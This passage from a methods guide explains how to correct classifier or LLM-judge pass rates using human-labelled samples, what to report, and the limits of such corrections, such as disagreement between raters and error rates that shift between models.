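Each model needs its own labelled sample, and comparisons need more labels than single estimates. With the hypothetical classifier and 200 labels per model, the margin of error on the difference between two models is about 8 points. Reducing it to 4 points would take nearly 900 labels per model.

If both models responded to the same inputs, people should label both outputs for each sampled input. Analysing the difference within each pair then removes variation caused by some inputs being harder than others. Chen, Guo and Li show that the number of human labels a classifier saves in this case depends on how well it predicts these differences. A classifier that is good at spotting hard inputs but poor at telling which output is better would save very few.

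### Reporting the result

A good report gives the raw pass rate, the corrected estimate and its uncertainty. For the sample above, it could read: "The classifier accepted 86% of 100,000 outputs. People accepted 150 of a random 200. The tuned estimate of human validity is 74%, with a 95% confidence interval of 68% to 80%." If the report also includes the four counts (141, 37, 9 and 13), readers can calculate the error rates, the correlation and the other estimates.

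Fiedler and Arawjo each provide a checklist. Between them, they ask researchers to report:

- the exact version of the judge, and its prompt and settings
- how they chose the labelled outputs, and whether any had a part in building the judge
- how many people rated each output, how well they agreed and how the ratings became one label
- sensitivity, specificity and the correlation with people, separately for each model
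- which correction they used, and whether models shared any error rates
- which sources of chance the confidence interval includes

Classifier scores need correction even when the classifier agrees closely with people. Suppose people judge the same share of two models' outputs valid, but the classifier overrates one model by 5 percentage points. With 10,000 outputs from each, a standard test on the raw verdicts would show a highly significant difference between the models. In Arawjo's simulations of yes-or-no ratings, a judge with a kappa of 0.81, usually considered almost perfect agreement, could still produce a false finding about 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

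### What correction cannot fix

All of these methods assume the human labels are correct. Lee and colleagues state this assumption and leave disagreement between people for future work. If raters from one culture accept 71% of the circumstances and raters from another would accept 60%, every correction based on the first group's labels will move the estimate towards 71%. More labels from that group would only narrow the interval around that figure.

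A correction also applies only to the outputs it came from. The −15 points in the invented case reflect both the classifier's errors and this model's mix of valid and invalid text. Either can change with a new model or round of training, which is another reason to collect fresh labels each time. If people accept 35 of 50 outputs from a new model and the classifier accepts 36, the sample gives a correction of −2 points, so the old one is probably wrong for that model.

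Correcting the average doesn't change any individual verdict. In the invented case, 23% of the outputs the classifier accepts are invalid and 36% of those it rejects are valid, both before and after the correction. A researcher can report that about 71% of the 100,000 circumstances are valid, but still can't tell which ones. Someone who wants to release only the valid ones needs a better classifier, a stricter threshold or people to read them.
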